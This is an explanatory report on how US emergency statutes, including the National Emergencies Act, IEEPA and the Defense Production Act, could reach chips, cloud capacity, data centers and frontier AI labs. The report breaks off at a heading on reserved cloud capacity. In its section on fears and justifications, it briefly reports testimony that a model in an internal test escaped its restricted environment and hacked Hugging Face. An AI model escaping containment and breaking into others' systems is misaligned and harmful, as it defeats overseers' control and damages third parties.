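# US emergency powers over computing infrastructure and AI companies

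## What an emergency power is and what it could control in AI

An emergency power is a legal authority that lets a government act faster, or intrude further on private business, than the law ordinarily permits. The US emergency powers that matter most to industry come from laws Congress has passed over the past century. These laws let a president make companies fill government orders before private ones, block transactions with a foreign connection, demand information from companies, and close or take over communications facilities. Congress wrote them with munitions, radio stations and foreign assets in mind, but several could also apply to compute (the chips, servers, data centers and cloud services that train and run AI models) and to frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable models.

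No statute gives the president a general power to do whatever an emergency seems to require, and the Constitution does not expressly grant one. Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, writes that presidential emergency authority comes mainly from Congress. Presidents have sometimes claimed more. Theodore Roosevelt believed a president could do anything the nation needed unless the Constitution or a statute forbade it. His successor, William Howard Taft, replied that a president has only the powers that can be traced to a specific grant. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* (2020) describes both views and finds that presidents have taken various positions between them. In the Steel Seizure case of 1952, the Supreme Court took a position closer to Taft's on the seizure of private industry. For an AI company facing a government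 order, the practical question is therefore nearly always which statute the order relies on.

Every emergency-power statute has a trigger (what must happen before the president may act), a target (whom or what the action may touch) and limits. For example, the trigger in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is an "unusual and extraordinary threat" arising wholly or largely abroad, together with a declared national emergency. Its target is property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. It limits the president to a list of actions, which include investigating, regulating, blocking, compelling and prohibiting dealings in that property.

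Courts hold presidents to such lists. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six Supreme Court justices held that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs, because its list includes no power to tax and no president had found one there in half a century. Three of the six also applied the major questions doctrine, under which courts want clear words from Congress before accepting an executive claim to a power of vast economic or political importance. They wrote that the doctrine has no exception for emergency statutes. The other three thought the doctrine unnecessary to the result, so that statement lacks a majority. An administration planning a novel order over AI would still be unwise to ignore it.

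### What sets a power off

A president can gain these powers by declaring a national emergency or by making a finding that a particular statute requires. War or the threat of war can also make them available. Some of the strongest powers over industry don't require a declared emergency.

A national emergency declaration is a presidential proclamation or order under the National Emergencies Act of 1976 (NEA). It makes available standby powers that Congress has already written into law. Goitein counts 137 statutory provisions that grant such powers, on subjects from agriculture to communications. The president has broad discretion over when to declare an emergency. However, the U.S. Code's *Declaration of national emergency by Executive order*, a section of the NEA, bars officials from using an emergency power until the president has named the provision of law that supplies it. A president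 who declared an "AI emergency" without naming a statute would therefore gain no emergency powers. A declaration also cannot create a power that Congress never granted. When President Trump suggested that he would declare an emergency to keep control of the police in Washington, D.C., Goitein pointed out that none of the 137 provisions concerns that police force.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) lets the president direct and finance private production for national defense. Its central provision, *Priority in contracts and orders* in the U.S. Code, applies to contracts that the president "deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense." That finding is sufficient without a declared emergency. The definition of national defense is broad, and Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) note in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* that it now includes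 homeland security, energy production, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. Other parts of the DPA require their own findings. For example, the president found conditions that "may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs" in a memorandum to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*.

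Congress may tighten the DPA's requirement for a general finding. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a House bill, H.R. 7688, that would limit the priority power to a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 in April 2026. If enacted, it would bring the DPA's most forceful provisions much closer to the NEA model, which requires a declared national emergency.

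War is the oldest trigger for emergency powers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Declarations of War and Authorizations for the Use of Military Force* (2013), a formal declaration of war automatically activates many standby powers over trade, transportation, communications and manufacturing. An authorization for the use of military force, the form Congress has preferred since World War II, appears to activate none automatically. But some war powers require much less than a declaration. Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, which covers presidential control of communications, sets different triggers for different powers. The president may give chosen messages priority on the networks only during an actual war. Powers over wire facilities require only a proclaimed threat of war, and powers over radio stations can also be triggered by a "state of public peril or disaster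 or other national emergency." It could therefore matter whether a data center resembles a wire facility, a radio station or neither, because that could determine whether a president needs a threat of war or only a disaster to use these powers over it.

### What there is to control, and who holds it

In July 2026, Asad Ramzanali, who directs AI and technology policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, described the AI industry to a Senate subcommittee as a set of layers (*Testimony of Asad Ramzanali*, 2026). Applications are built on AI models, models run on cloud computing, the cloud runs in data centers, and data centers are full of chips. Data centers also need electricity, water for cooling, and fiber-optic cable. Ramzanali calls this an oversimplification, but it is useful for legal purposes because different companies hold different layers and an order has to name the party it applies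 to.

Chips are the bottom layer. Nvidia designs most of the chips that train frontier models, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes them, mostly in Taiwan. A US order can reach Nvidia's sales and the chips already installed in the United States, but it cannot direct a factory in Taiwan. The buildings that house the chips belong to large cloud companies, AI companies, or landlords who lease space to them. A chip in a working data center is much more useful than one in a warehouse because it already has power, cooling and a network.

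Data centers get electricity from utilities and, increasingly, from generators their owners build on site. Regional grid operators decide how power moves, and telecommunications carriers own much of the fiber. Whoever controls the electricity or the fiber can idle a data center without controlling its servers, but cutting off either one to stop AI would also stop the hospital records and payroll systems on the same site.

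Cloud capacity is computing time that customers rent. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the largest sellers in the United States, and many AI developers rent from them. The DPA's allocation power originally covered "materials and facilities". Congress added "services" in 1991, which gives the government a much stronger textual claim to cloud capacity.

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run it. A lab with a closed model guards its weights but often stores copies on a cloud company's servers, which gives that company physical custody of weights it does not own. Developers of open-weight models publish their weights, and an order to the developer cannot recall copies that others have already downloaded.

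Most people never handle a model's weights. They send requests to a running model, and the lab decides who may do so. Ramzanali gives the example of Windsurf, a coding application built partly on Anthropic's models. Anthropic cut back Windsurf's access to its leading Claude models after press reports that OpenAI was about to buy the company. Windsurf kept its chips and data, but for a business built on another company's model, losing access can be nearly as bad as losing those.

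The last layer is the engineers who know how to train and repair a frontier model. They work for the labs under ordinary employment contracts, which the DPA expressly excludes from its priority power, so they may resign even if an order binds the company. The DPA does let the government call industry executives into service from a pool, but only those who have volunteered to join it.

Some companies operate at several layers of the AI stack. Google designs chips, runs data centers, sells cloud capacity and trains frontier models, so a single order to Google could affect more of these layers than an order to a lab that rents all its computing power.

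### Six things a government might want

The government "taking control" of AI can mean several things that the law treats separately. Suppose an agency needs a large block of AI chips to defend the power grid against a cyberattack. It might only want to be served before a cloud company's other customers, which it can do with a priority order, also known as a rated order. If capacity is too short for that to be enough, the agency might want to redirect it with an allocation order, which tells the provider how much each class of customer may have. Or the provider might not want the work at all, and the agency would need to compel the service. The Defense Production Act (DPA) allows the president to require any person found capable of performing an order to accept it. The government's dispute with Anthropic in February 2026 raised the question of how far that power reaches when the "service"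 is a model its maker would rather not supply, or would have to alter.

The government might instead want information, such as what a lab is training and how well it protects the weights. Section 705 of the DPA lets the government obtain this by regulation, subpoena or other means. Bullock and colleagues concluded that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI relied on Section 705 when it required developers to report safety-test results. The government might also want to stop a foreign customer from using a model, or shut down the model itself. In the extreme case, it might want to take possession of a facility and run it.

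| Aim | Main statute | What must come first |
|---|---|---|
| Go first in the queue | DPA, section 101 (priority order) | A finding that the contract is necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense |
| Redirect capacity | DPA, section 101 (allocation order) | A national-defense finding; to control a material's general distribution in the civilian market, also findings of scarcity and hardship |
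| Compel a service | DPA, section 101 (required acceptance) | A national-defense finding, and a finding that the company can do the work |
| Obtain information | DPA, section 705 | A judgment that the information is needed to enforce or administer the DPA |
| Stop a service | IEEPA | A declared national emergency over a foreign threat, and a foreign interest in the property |
| Take possession | Section 706, for communications facilities | For wire, a proclaimed state or threat of war; for radio, other emergencies as well |

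The DPA fills four of the six rows, so its expiry date is unusually important. Most of its powers lapse on a set date unless Congress renews them, and in August 2026 the Congressional Research Service gave that date as September 30. A stopgap funding act became law in early September and, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, funds the government through December 11. A draft of that act from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included a section extending the DPA. Brief renewals like this can fail, and Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, records lapses in 1990–91 and in October and November 2025.

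The lower two rows are the weakest. IEEPA requires a foreign connection, which a purely domestic service may lack. The Commerce Department used export controls rather than IEEPA for the June 2026 order that withdrew two AI models. As for possession, the DPA once let the government requisition property, but Congress let that title expire in 1953. The remaining seizure powers are narrower, and it is far from clear that Section 706 covers a modern data center. Bullock and colleagues thought its language on "devices" might extend to computers and servers, but considered its use for AI oversight unlikely.

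### Why some fear these powers and others want them

The fear is that emergency law and AI would each make the other more dangerous. Goitein describes rule by emergency as a hallmark of authoritarian government, because a leader who gains power from a crisis has reason to exploit crises or invent them. She counts nine national emergencies that President Trump declared in the first eight months of his second term, and she thinks almost all of them were meant to get around Congress on policy. Goitein writes about emergency rule in general, but the same concern applies to AI. To take over a traditional industry, a president has to command thousands of firms and their workers. Frontier AI depends on a few labs and cloud companies, so a handful of orders could give one office priority access to the best models while denying them to everyone else. If those models can do the work of analysts, programmers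 and investigators, the office would also need fewer people, who might refuse unlawful instructions. This argument assumes that officials would stretch the statutes and that courts would be slow to stop them. Goitein's examples support the first assumption better than the second, since judges have blocked several of the actions she describes.

Those who want the government to be able to act quickly point to the dangers of the models themselves. Bullock and colleagues cite the possibility that a frontier model could help terrorists or hostile states obtain biological or chemical weapons, or carry out devastating cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They observed in 2024 that new legislation might be months or years away, and that until then the government would have only existing laws to use. The cyber risk has since become less hypothetical. Ramzanali told senators that during an internal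 OpenAI test in July 2026, a model with reduced safeguards escaped its restricted environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An incident like this can unfold in hours, faster than Congress can legislate. Goitein herself accepts that emergency powers are meant to give a president room to act until the danger passes or Congress has time to respond.

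The two camps disagree less about method than their fears suggest. Ramzanali proposes mandatory government testing before a model's release, which would apply whether or not anyone had declared an emergency. Bullock and colleagues surveyed every existing power they could find and concluded that a full licensing system for AI would almost certainly need new legislation, and that presidents should seldom create such systems by decree.

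## Declaring a national emergency and the powers this activates

The National Emergencies Act (NEA) grew out of an attempt to end the emergency that President Truman declared in December 1950 over the fighting in Korea. Two decades later, the government was still relying on it for the war in Vietnam. Senators Frank Church and Charles Mathias persuaded the Senate to create a special committee to study what would happen if that emergency ended. The committee found three more emergencies that no president had ended: Franklin Roosevelt's bank emergency of 1933, and two that Richard Nixon had declared, over a postal strike in 1970 and the balance of payments in 1971. The Congressional Research Service explains that each of the four had activated all the standby powers, whatever their subject. The committee identified about 470 provisions that gave the executive extraordinary emergency authority,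 and it found no process for automatically ending the old proclamations.

The NEA, which Congress passed in 1976, ended the powers that rested on the four old proclamations and set rules for future ones. An emergency would expire after a year unless the president renewed it, each chamber would consider every six months whether to end it, and Congress could end it at any time by concurrent resolution, which doesn't need the president's signature. *Reforming the National Emergencies Act*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), calls these the law's three primary safeguards and judges them insufficient, partly because a 1983 Supreme Court ruling made such concurrent resolutions ineffective. To end an emergency, Congress now needs either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

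### From signature to renewal

The Federal Register's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026) reproduces an order, signed by President Trump on August 26, 2026, that illustrates how a declaration works. Trump first found that foreign-made equipment in the electricity grid posed an "unusual and extraordinary threat," then declared a national emergency to deal with it. He said the threat had become more acute partly because the growth of data centers and AI increases the country's dependence on reliable power.

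The NEA requires the president to send a declaration to Congress immediately and publish it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The Register received this declaration on August 28 and scheduled it for publication on August 31. But the prohibitions applied to transactions begun after August 26, so a company could sign a forbidden contract several days before publication.

Section 301 of the NEA requires a president to name the statutes relied on. This was the main change from the old system, in which one proclamation activated every emergency power. Trump named IEEPA. (His order also cites "section 301 of title 3," a different law about how presidents delegate their functions.) A president can name more statutes in later orders, as long as those orders also go to Congress and the Federal Register, so an emergency can start narrow and widen over time. George W. Bush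 declared an emergency three days after the September 11 attacks, and Trump was still amending a related order on military reservists in October 2017, according to *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, a running list kept by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University.

The August order directed the secretary of energy to decide which transactions are too risky and to publish any necessary rules within 120 days. It did not itself impose requirements on any particular company. Most emergency orders on industry follow this pattern, so a company may not learn exactly what it must do until months after the declaration.

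To continue a national emergency, the president must publish a notice and send it to Congress within the 90 days before each anniversary. The notice can be very short. When Trump renewed the post-9/11 emergency in September 2026, the reason he gave was that "the terrorist threat continues" (Zhang, 2026, *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*). Renewal requires neither a vote in Congress nor new evidence from the president.

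If no renewal notice appears, the emergency ends. Trump's May 2020 order declared an emergency over the power grid. President Biden suspended the order for 90 days on taking office, and the Brennan Center found no sign that anyone formally ended or renewed the emergency, so under the NEA it would have expired in May 2021. Trump therefore needed a new declaration for the August 2026 order, which the law firm Pillsbury describes as reviving and expanding the 2020 approach.

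### What counts as an emergency

The NEA does not define "emergency." The Congressional Research Service draws on dictionaries, scholars and a 1934 Supreme Court opinion to describe one as sudden, dangerous and in need of immediate action. The NEA lets the president decide whether these conditions exist. Trump tested the limits of that discretion in 2019, when he declared an emergency at the southern border to pay for a wall after Congress had repeatedly refused the money. Goitein notes that Trump remarked, "I didn't need to do this," and that unlawful crossings were then near a 40-year low.

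Judges have been reluctant to supply a definition. When opponents of the 1985 embargo on Nicaragua argued that the country posed no real threat to the United States, a federal district court in Massachusetts held that this was a political question, which courts leave to the president and Congress (*Beacon Products v. Reagan*, 1986). The lawsuits over the border wall were mainly about whether the spending laws allowed the project. The Court of International Trade went a little further in *V.O.S. Selections v. Trump* (2025), holding that some of Trump's tariffs did not "deal with" the threat he had declared, which IEEPA requires them to do. But it was reviewing the connection between the threat and the remedy, and the Supreme Court later settled the tariff cases without deciding that point.

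A frontier lab challenging an order issued under an "AI emergency" would probably lose if it argued that no emergency existed, but would have a better chance arguing that the statute behind the order did not permit it. Individual statutes often add requirements that the NEA lacks, such as a foreign threat under IEEPA.

### Could an existing emergency be enough?

The Brennan Center lists 91 declarations under the NEA up to June 24, 2026. Its renewal records indicate that 47 were still in force on that date. The power-grid order in August added one, which makes 48 if Trump has let none lapse since. The oldest still in force dates from November 14, 1979, when President Carter blocked Iranian government property during the hostage crisis. An analysis of the center's data in The Spokesman-Review found that presidents declared an average of about seven emergencies per four-year term between 1981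 and the start of Trump's second term. Trump declared at least twelve in the first twenty months of his second term.

Several emergencies already in force concern computing. Trump declared one in May 2019 over the supply chain for information and communications technology, and renewed it in May 2026. Another, from 2015, covers malicious cyber activity. A third, which Biden declared in 2023, covers American investment in AI and other sensitive technologies in countries of concern. A president who wanted to act against an AI company might prefer to build on one of these, because a new declaration attracts attention.

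Whether an existing emergency would suffice depends mostly on the company. IEEPA's powers "may not be exercised for any other purpose" than dealing with the declared threat, and a new threat requires a new declaration. The 2019 emergency concerns technology supplied by companies that a foreign adversary owns, controls or can direct. The Commerce Department used it in 2024 to ban sales of antivirus software from Kaspersky, a Russian company. It would very likely also suffice if the department wanted to stop American businesses from using an AI service run by a Chinese developer, because the service would raise the kind of risk that Trump described in 2019.

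The 2019 emergency does not cover an American lab whose new model has proved good at breaking into computer networks, because the danger comes from the lab's own model and no foreign adversary controls the lab. A president would need to declare a new emergency, and would still have to find a foreign source for the threat and a foreign interest in the property. If the lab bought equipment from a Chinese supplier, the 2019 emergency could apply, but an order could then reach only that purchase.

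In his 2023 order on AI, Biden relied on the 2015 cyber emergency to propose that American cloud companies report foreign customers who were training large models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. The 2015 declaration was about hacking and didn't mention training AI models, so the proposal relied on the argument that such a model might help a hacker. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before any court had considered whether that link was close enough. The order is still a useful precedent for an administration that wants to regulate access to compute without declaring an AI emergency.

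Unlike IEEPA, the NEA does not generally require a power to be related to the emergency that activates it. The president only has to name the statute that grants the power. If that statute doesn't require a connection either, a president could issue an order invoking it under an emergency declared decades ago. Dozens of emergencies are in force, so the need for a declaration is seldom much of an obstacle.

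### The inventory of standby powers

The usual source for the powers that a declaration activates is the Brennan Center's *A Guide to Emergency Powers and their Use*, first published in December 2018. It now lists 137 provisions that a president can activate alone and 13 that require action by Congress, which add up to the 150 that Michigan Public (2025) reports. The 2019 edition listed 123 and 13, according to the Brennan Center (2019). The Senate committee's count of 470 is much higher, partly because it also included extraordinary powers that needed no declaration.

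The guide came out of a two-year research project. The Brennan Center says its staff catalogued every statutory power that a presidential declaration of national emergency makes available, then researched when and in what circumstances presidents had invoked each one. They update the guide as Congress enacts new powers. The number of provisions is only a rough measure of presidential power, though, because IEEPA counts the same as a rule about dumping garbage at sea.

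Presidents have used some powers in the inventory far more than others. All but a few of the 91 declarations on the center's list involved IEEPA, mostly to sanction foreign governments and groups. Many of the other powers have rarely or never been used in modern times, so courts have had few chances to interpret them.

Only a few of these powers could affect compute or frontier labs in a significant way.

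| Statute | What it permits | What it could reach in AI | Past use |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEPA | Blocking or regulating dealings in property with a foreign interest | Chips, cloud capacity and model access, when a foreign party is involved | Most declarations since 1979 |
| Section 706 of the Communications Act | Controlling or closing radio facilities; for wire facilities, only in war or a proclaimed threat of war | Networks that connect data centers, and possibly the data centers | World War II |
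| 10 U.S.C. 2808 | Military construction that Congress has not authorized | Data centers and power supplies on military sites | The 1990 Gulf crisis, the response to September 11, the 2019 border wall |
| Public Law 85-804 | Contract changes and indemnities that ordinary procurement law would not allow | Cloud and model contracts with willing companies | Relief and indemnities for defense contractors, including a maker of anthrax vaccine |
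| DPA Title III waivers | Loans and purchases without some of the usual notices and approvals | Chip plants, power equipment and other supply | The COVID-19 emergency in 2020 |
| 10 U.S.C. 12302 | Calling up as many as one million reservists for up to two years | Engineers who also serve in the reserves | The response to September 11 |

The reserve power is one of the few emergency statutes that could apply to a lab's engineers personally, though only to those already in the reserves. In 2025 the Army commissioned several technology executives, including one from OpenAI, as reserve officers. The military might get the help of a few experts through a call-up, but it could not use one to staff a lab with people who had never joined.

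### Military construction and the border wall

Section 2808 of title 10 lets the secretary of defense undertake military construction that Congress has not authorized. The president must have declared a national emergency that requires the use of the armed forces, and the projects must be necessary to support that use. The money must come from military construction funds that Congress has appropriated and the department has not yet committed.

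Trump invoked this power in his 2019 declaration, and the Defense Department redirected $3.6 billion from other military projects to the border wall. The statute covers work on military installations, so the government assigned land along the border to Fort Bliss, an Army base in Texas. The Cato Institute notes that broad majorities in both chambers of Congress voted to end the emergency, but they were too small to override Trump's veto. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals held in 2020 that the wall was neither military construction nor necessary to support the troops. Part of the wall was built anyway, because the courts had put their orders on hold during the appeals. An administration in a hurry to build a data center might likewise start construction before the courts settle whether it is legal.

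If a president declared an emergency after a large AI-assisted cyberattack and wanted a secure data center on an Air Force base, the project would fit section 2808 much better than the border wall did. The base is a military installation, and if the armed forces were defending networks against the attack, the computing might well support that work. The main difficulty would be money. In a defense act that became law in January 2021, Congress limited spending under section 2808 to $100 million per emergency when all the construction is inside the United States, and $500 million otherwise. A frontier data center costs billions of dollars even without the chips, while $100 million would pay for a modest secure facility or some backup power.

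Section 2808 also gives the government no right to privately owned chips. The department would have to buy them, or use a different law to get its orders filled ahead of other customers'.

### Contract relief and the DPA's spending limits

Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, is useful when the government already has a willing contractor. It lets the president authorize agencies to make or amend contracts, or pay contractors in advance, without regard to other contracting laws when this would help the national defense. Agencies have also used it to promise that the government will cover losses from unusually hazardous risks that a contractor cannot insure.

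A lab asked to run its model inside a power company's control systems might worry about being sued if the model caused a blackout. The government could use Public Law 85-804 to offer the lab an indemnity, but an agency would first have to decide that an AI failure counts as an unusually hazardous risk. The statute does not let the government force the lab to sign a contract. It operates only during a declared national emergency and for six months afterward, but the National Emergencies Act exempts it from that Act's procedures. An agency with the necessary delegation can therefore rely on an emergency already in force, without waiting for an order that names the statute.

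A declaration also lets the president waive limits on financial aid under Title III of the DPA, which supports private production through loans, loan guarantees and purchases. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president must ordinarily notify congressional committees before loans or guarantees exceed a cumulative $50 million, and purchases and similar support above that amount require an act of Congress. The president can also waive these limits without a national emergency after finding that the aid is necessary to avert a shortage that would severely impair national defense. H.R. 7688, the pending House bill on the DPA, would remove the emergency waiver for loans and guarantees.

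For AI, this could mean faster government financing for chip plants or electrical transformers, but agencies would still need funds that Congress has appropriated.

### Powers that need no declaration

Much of what a government might want from an AI company does not depend on the NEA. Priority and allocation orders under Title I of the DPA need no declaration, and neither do the DPA's demands for information. Unless H.R. 7688 becomes law, a president could give an agency priority for cloud capacity without an emergency. Export controls also have a permanent statutory basis.

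Officials can also declare emergencies under other laws. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025) notes that a president can declare an emergency or major disaster under the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster law, without using the NEA. The secretary of health and human services can declare a public health emergency, and the secretary of energy has a separate emergency power over electricity. These declarations do not activate the 137 powers in the Brennan Center's guide. News reports that "an emergency has been declared" can therefore be misleading, because the consequences for a data center depend on which law the official used.

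### Draft orders kept ready for a crisis

The executive branch also keeps draft orders, proclamations and messages to Congress, called presidential emergency action documents, for a president to sign in a catastrophe. The practice began under President Eisenhower as part of planning for a nuclear attack, which the government feared would leave no time to draft anything. The government has never published a current set, so outsiders rely on budget papers, old memoranda and records in presidential libraries to learn about them.

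Those records suggest that early drafts went well beyond powers Congress had granted. Cold War plans included detaining people considered dangerous, suspending habeas corpus (the right to challenge one's detention in court) and censoring news. Later administrations revised the collection, which held 56 documents in 2018, according to Justice Department records. Records released by George W. Bush's presidential library in 2022 show that officials had worked on at least one document to carry out Section 706, the law on control of communications. A president may therefore already have a draft order covering some of the networks that data centers use.

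No public record shows a draft order about AI models or compute. One could exist, because the government has long planned for attacks on communications and power systems, but outsiders cannot tell. If signed, such an order would have only the legal force of the statute or constitutional power behind it. Having a draft ready would save the government time, and in a crisis a company might have only hours to decide whether to obey an order that no outside lawyer had seen.

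## Priority orders: putting the government first in the queue

President Truman signed the DPA in September 1950, early in the Korean War, when the armed forces needed equipment from factories already busy with civilian orders. The act originally had seven titles, and Congress repealed four in 2009, according to notes in the U.S. Code (2023). Title I contains the priority and allocation powers, and Title III provides financial aid for production. Title VII contains the definitions, along with powers to gather information and to approve agreements between competitors.

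An agency can use Title I only to promote the "national defense," but Congress has widened that term to include space programs (1970), emergency preparedness (1994), critical infrastructure (2003) and homeland security (2009). Defending hospitals or the power grid against a cyberattack would now qualify even without military involvement. An agency that wanted chips to help American companies outsell Chinese competitors would have a weaker claim, though officials would have some room to argue because the definition also covers "any directly related activity." In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) objects that this "ever-expanding definition" has turned a wartime law into a general tool of economic intervention. He is concerned mainly with subsidies, but the same definition governs priority orders.

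### Who can place a rated order

Section 101(a) of the DPA lets the president put national-defense contracts first and, to make that priority effective, require capable companies to accept them. Presidents have used the section's broader allocation power much less.

President Obama delegated the priority power to six departments in 2012 through Executive Order 13603, whose text appears in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Civilian personnel*. Agriculture has authority over food, Energy over energy, Health and Human Services over health resources, Transportation over civil transportation, and Defense over water. Commerce has authority over everything else, including chips, servers and cloud services. An agency that needs both accelerators (the specialized chips that run AI models) and the electricity to power them may therefore have to work under two departments' rules.

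The secretary of defense, energy or homeland security, not Commerce, decides which programs qualify for priority, by determining in writing that a program is necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. Commerce has authorized five agencies to place rated orders for approved programs: those three departments, Health and Human Services, and the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government. If two secretaries want the same scarce chips and cannot agree on whose need is more urgent, the dispute goes to the president.

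One private company can also place a rated order with another, because government contractors must often use rated orders to buy what they need. Some priority authority for military needs comes from a separate law, the Selective Service Act, so it could remain in force if the DPA lapsed.

### How a rated order works

The Commerce rules (15 CFR part 700) require a rated order to include a priority rating, a specific delivery date ("as soon as possible" does not count), an authorized signature, and a statement that the supplier must follow the rules.

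A rating such as DO-A7 or DX-A2 combines a rank (DO or DX) with a program code. A7 stands for defense electronics and communications equipment, and A2 stands for missiles and space. DO orders take precedence over unrated orders, and DX orders take precedence over both. Commerce can issue a directive that outranks a DX order.

A supplier has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order. It must give written reasons for a rejection. Because an emergency such as a cyberattack may require a faster response, an agency can set a shorter deadline for emergency preparedness. The minimum is 12 hours if the agency is preparing for an imminent hazard and 6 hours if the hazard has already occurred, so a cloud provider could have to answer overnight, even on a weekend.

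The supplier must normally accept a rated order. If it cannot meet the delivery date, it must reject that date and offer the earliest one it can meet. It cannot reject a date to protect unrated orders, but a new DO order cannot delay a DO or DX order it has already accepted, and a new DX order cannot delay a DX order it has already accepted.

The rules also allow a supplier to refuse if:

- the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale or payment;
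- it does not supply the item or perform the service;
- it has the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in two years;
- the buyer is a private company that makes the item or performs the service itself; or
- accepting would violate another Commerce order under the DPA or related priority laws.

Commerce can override these grounds for rejecting an order. Bullock and colleagues point out that the grounds come from the department's rules, not the DPA, and argue that they would not stop a president from compelling acceptance by executive order.

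The exception for a supplier's own use could matter a lot in AI. A lab that bought 50,000 accelerators to train its own models, and never rented any to others, could refuse an order for computing time on them. If a company has sold some of what it normally keeps for itself, it must accept rated orders up to the quantity or share it sold in the past two years, whichever is greater. A cloud company that rents out 40 percent of its accelerators and keeps the rest for its own models might therefore argue that the government can claim only 40 percent. But the rules also cover deliveries between divisions of the same company, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Applicability of this part and official actions*. The government could reply that the cloud division's supply to the company's own AI lab is another unrated order.

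A supplier that accepts a priority order has to rearrange its schedule only as far as the delivery date requires. If a DO order is due on June 3 and a higher-ranked DX order on July 15, a supplier that can meet both dates doesn't have to change its schedule. If it cannot meet both, it must divert what it needs from lower-ranked orders, including goods that are finished and ready to ship. When two accepted orders of equal rank conflict, the one with the earlier delivery date goes first.

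Ratings also pass down the supply chain. A company making a navigation system under a DO-A3 order must put the same rating on its order for the semiconductors inside. A lab with a rated contract to run a cyber-defense model would use that rating to rent the accelerators it needed. If the cloud provider had to buy servers to fill the lab's order, it might need an agency's specific permission to pass the rating on, because the rules limit when a company can use a rating to expand a plant or buy production equipment. No one may use a rating to get more than an order requires, or to get it sooner than necessary.

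### Penalties and protection from lawsuits

Willfully disobeying a priority order is a crime. The U.S. Code section *Penalties* sets the maximum at a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both, and Congress has not amended it since 1950. A large cloud company could easily pay the fine, but its executives would take the possibility of prison seriously. The government can also ask a court for an injunction. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, writes that a lab resisting a DPA order would most likely comply under protest and immediately ask a judge for a temporary restraining order, which courts can sometimes grant within days.

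The U.S. Code's *Liability for compliance with invalid regulations* protects companies from damages and penalties for any act or omission that results "directly or indirectly" from complying with a DPA order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. A cloud provider can therefore break its promises to other customers without first checking whether the order is valid. Complying is safer for the provider, but its customers bear most of the loss. In return, the provider cannot charge more for a rated order than for a comparable unrated one.

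### Rulemaking and the courts

Agencies ordinarily make rules under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which requires public notice and a chance to comment. The U.S. Code's *Public participation in rulemaking* exempts DPA regulations from sections 551 through 559 of title 5, which contain the APA's rulemaking procedure, but still requires at least 30 days for public comment. In urgent and compelling circumstances, an agency can issue a temporary rule first and take comments before making it final.

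The exemption is even narrower for priority rules. Since 2009, section 101(d) of the DPA has required agencies to follow section 553, the APA's notice-and-comment provision, when issuing them. This requirement conflicts with the general exemption but probably prevails because it is later and more specific. Commerce followed that procedure in its most recent major revision, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation* (2024). It proposed the changes in February 2024, allowed 30 days for comments, received none, and published the final rule in July.

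None of this slows down an individual rated order, which is not a regulation. But the exemption does not cover the APA's provisions on judicial review, which are in a different chapter. Before 1992, the DPA excluded nearly the whole APA. A company can now ask a court to set aside a department's order as arbitrary or beyond the department's legal authority, although it may have to obey the order in the meantime.

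### How often the government uses priority orders

Rated orders are routine. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, the Defense Department estimated that it placed about 300,000 a year. *DPA Title I One Pager for Industry*, a guide from the defense trade association NDIA, gives mine-resistant vehicles and surveillance platforms as examples of the equipment involved. Rozenshtein calls priority orders the DPA's "workhorse" and notes that the government also uses them for software and IT services. These orders disrupt business less than their number suggests, because a rating changes the schedule only when a supplier cannot otherwise deliver on time.

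The best-known recent uses of the priority power came in 2020. Bullock and colleagues describe how the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Health and Human Services used it to require companies to produce ventilators and N95 masks on the government's timetable. Officials also gave priority ratings to orders for vaccine equipment and chemicals. In each case, the government was trying to speed up production. Bullock and colleagues think recent administrations have been hesitant to use Title I more aggressively.

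During California's electricity crisis of 2000–2001, the government used the DPA to keep natural gas flowing to the state and prevent blackouts. This is a useful precedent for AI because the gas was for civilian rather than military use. An agency could make a similar argument for giving a regional grid operator priority access to computing power during a cyberattack.

### Accelerators made in Taiwan

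Suppose the Defense Department places a DO order with Nvidia for 10,000 accelerators. Nvidia sells accelerators, so it would have to accept. If it had finished units in an American warehouse waiting for a commercial buyer, it would have to divert as many as it needed to meet the delivery date.

If Nvidia needed more chips, it would have to pass the rating to its manufacturer, TSMC. But the Commerce rules apply to transactions in US states, territories and possessions, so TSMC would have to honor the rating at its Arizona plant but not at its factories in Taiwan. The Defense Department has security-of-supply arrangements with some friendly countries to help with orders abroad. In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security added nine countries to its rules' list of these countries, including Japan and South Korea but not Taiwan.

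The government might not need TSMC's cooperation, though. Nvidia decides which customers get the chips TSMC makes for it, so it could send the next 10,000 to the department and make the others wait. That would work about as well as priority at the factory unless Nvidia was short of production capacity. It is less clear whether the order could reach accelerators that Nvidia ships directly from Taiwan to a buyer in another Asian country, since those chips might never enter the United States.

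### Reserved cloud capacity

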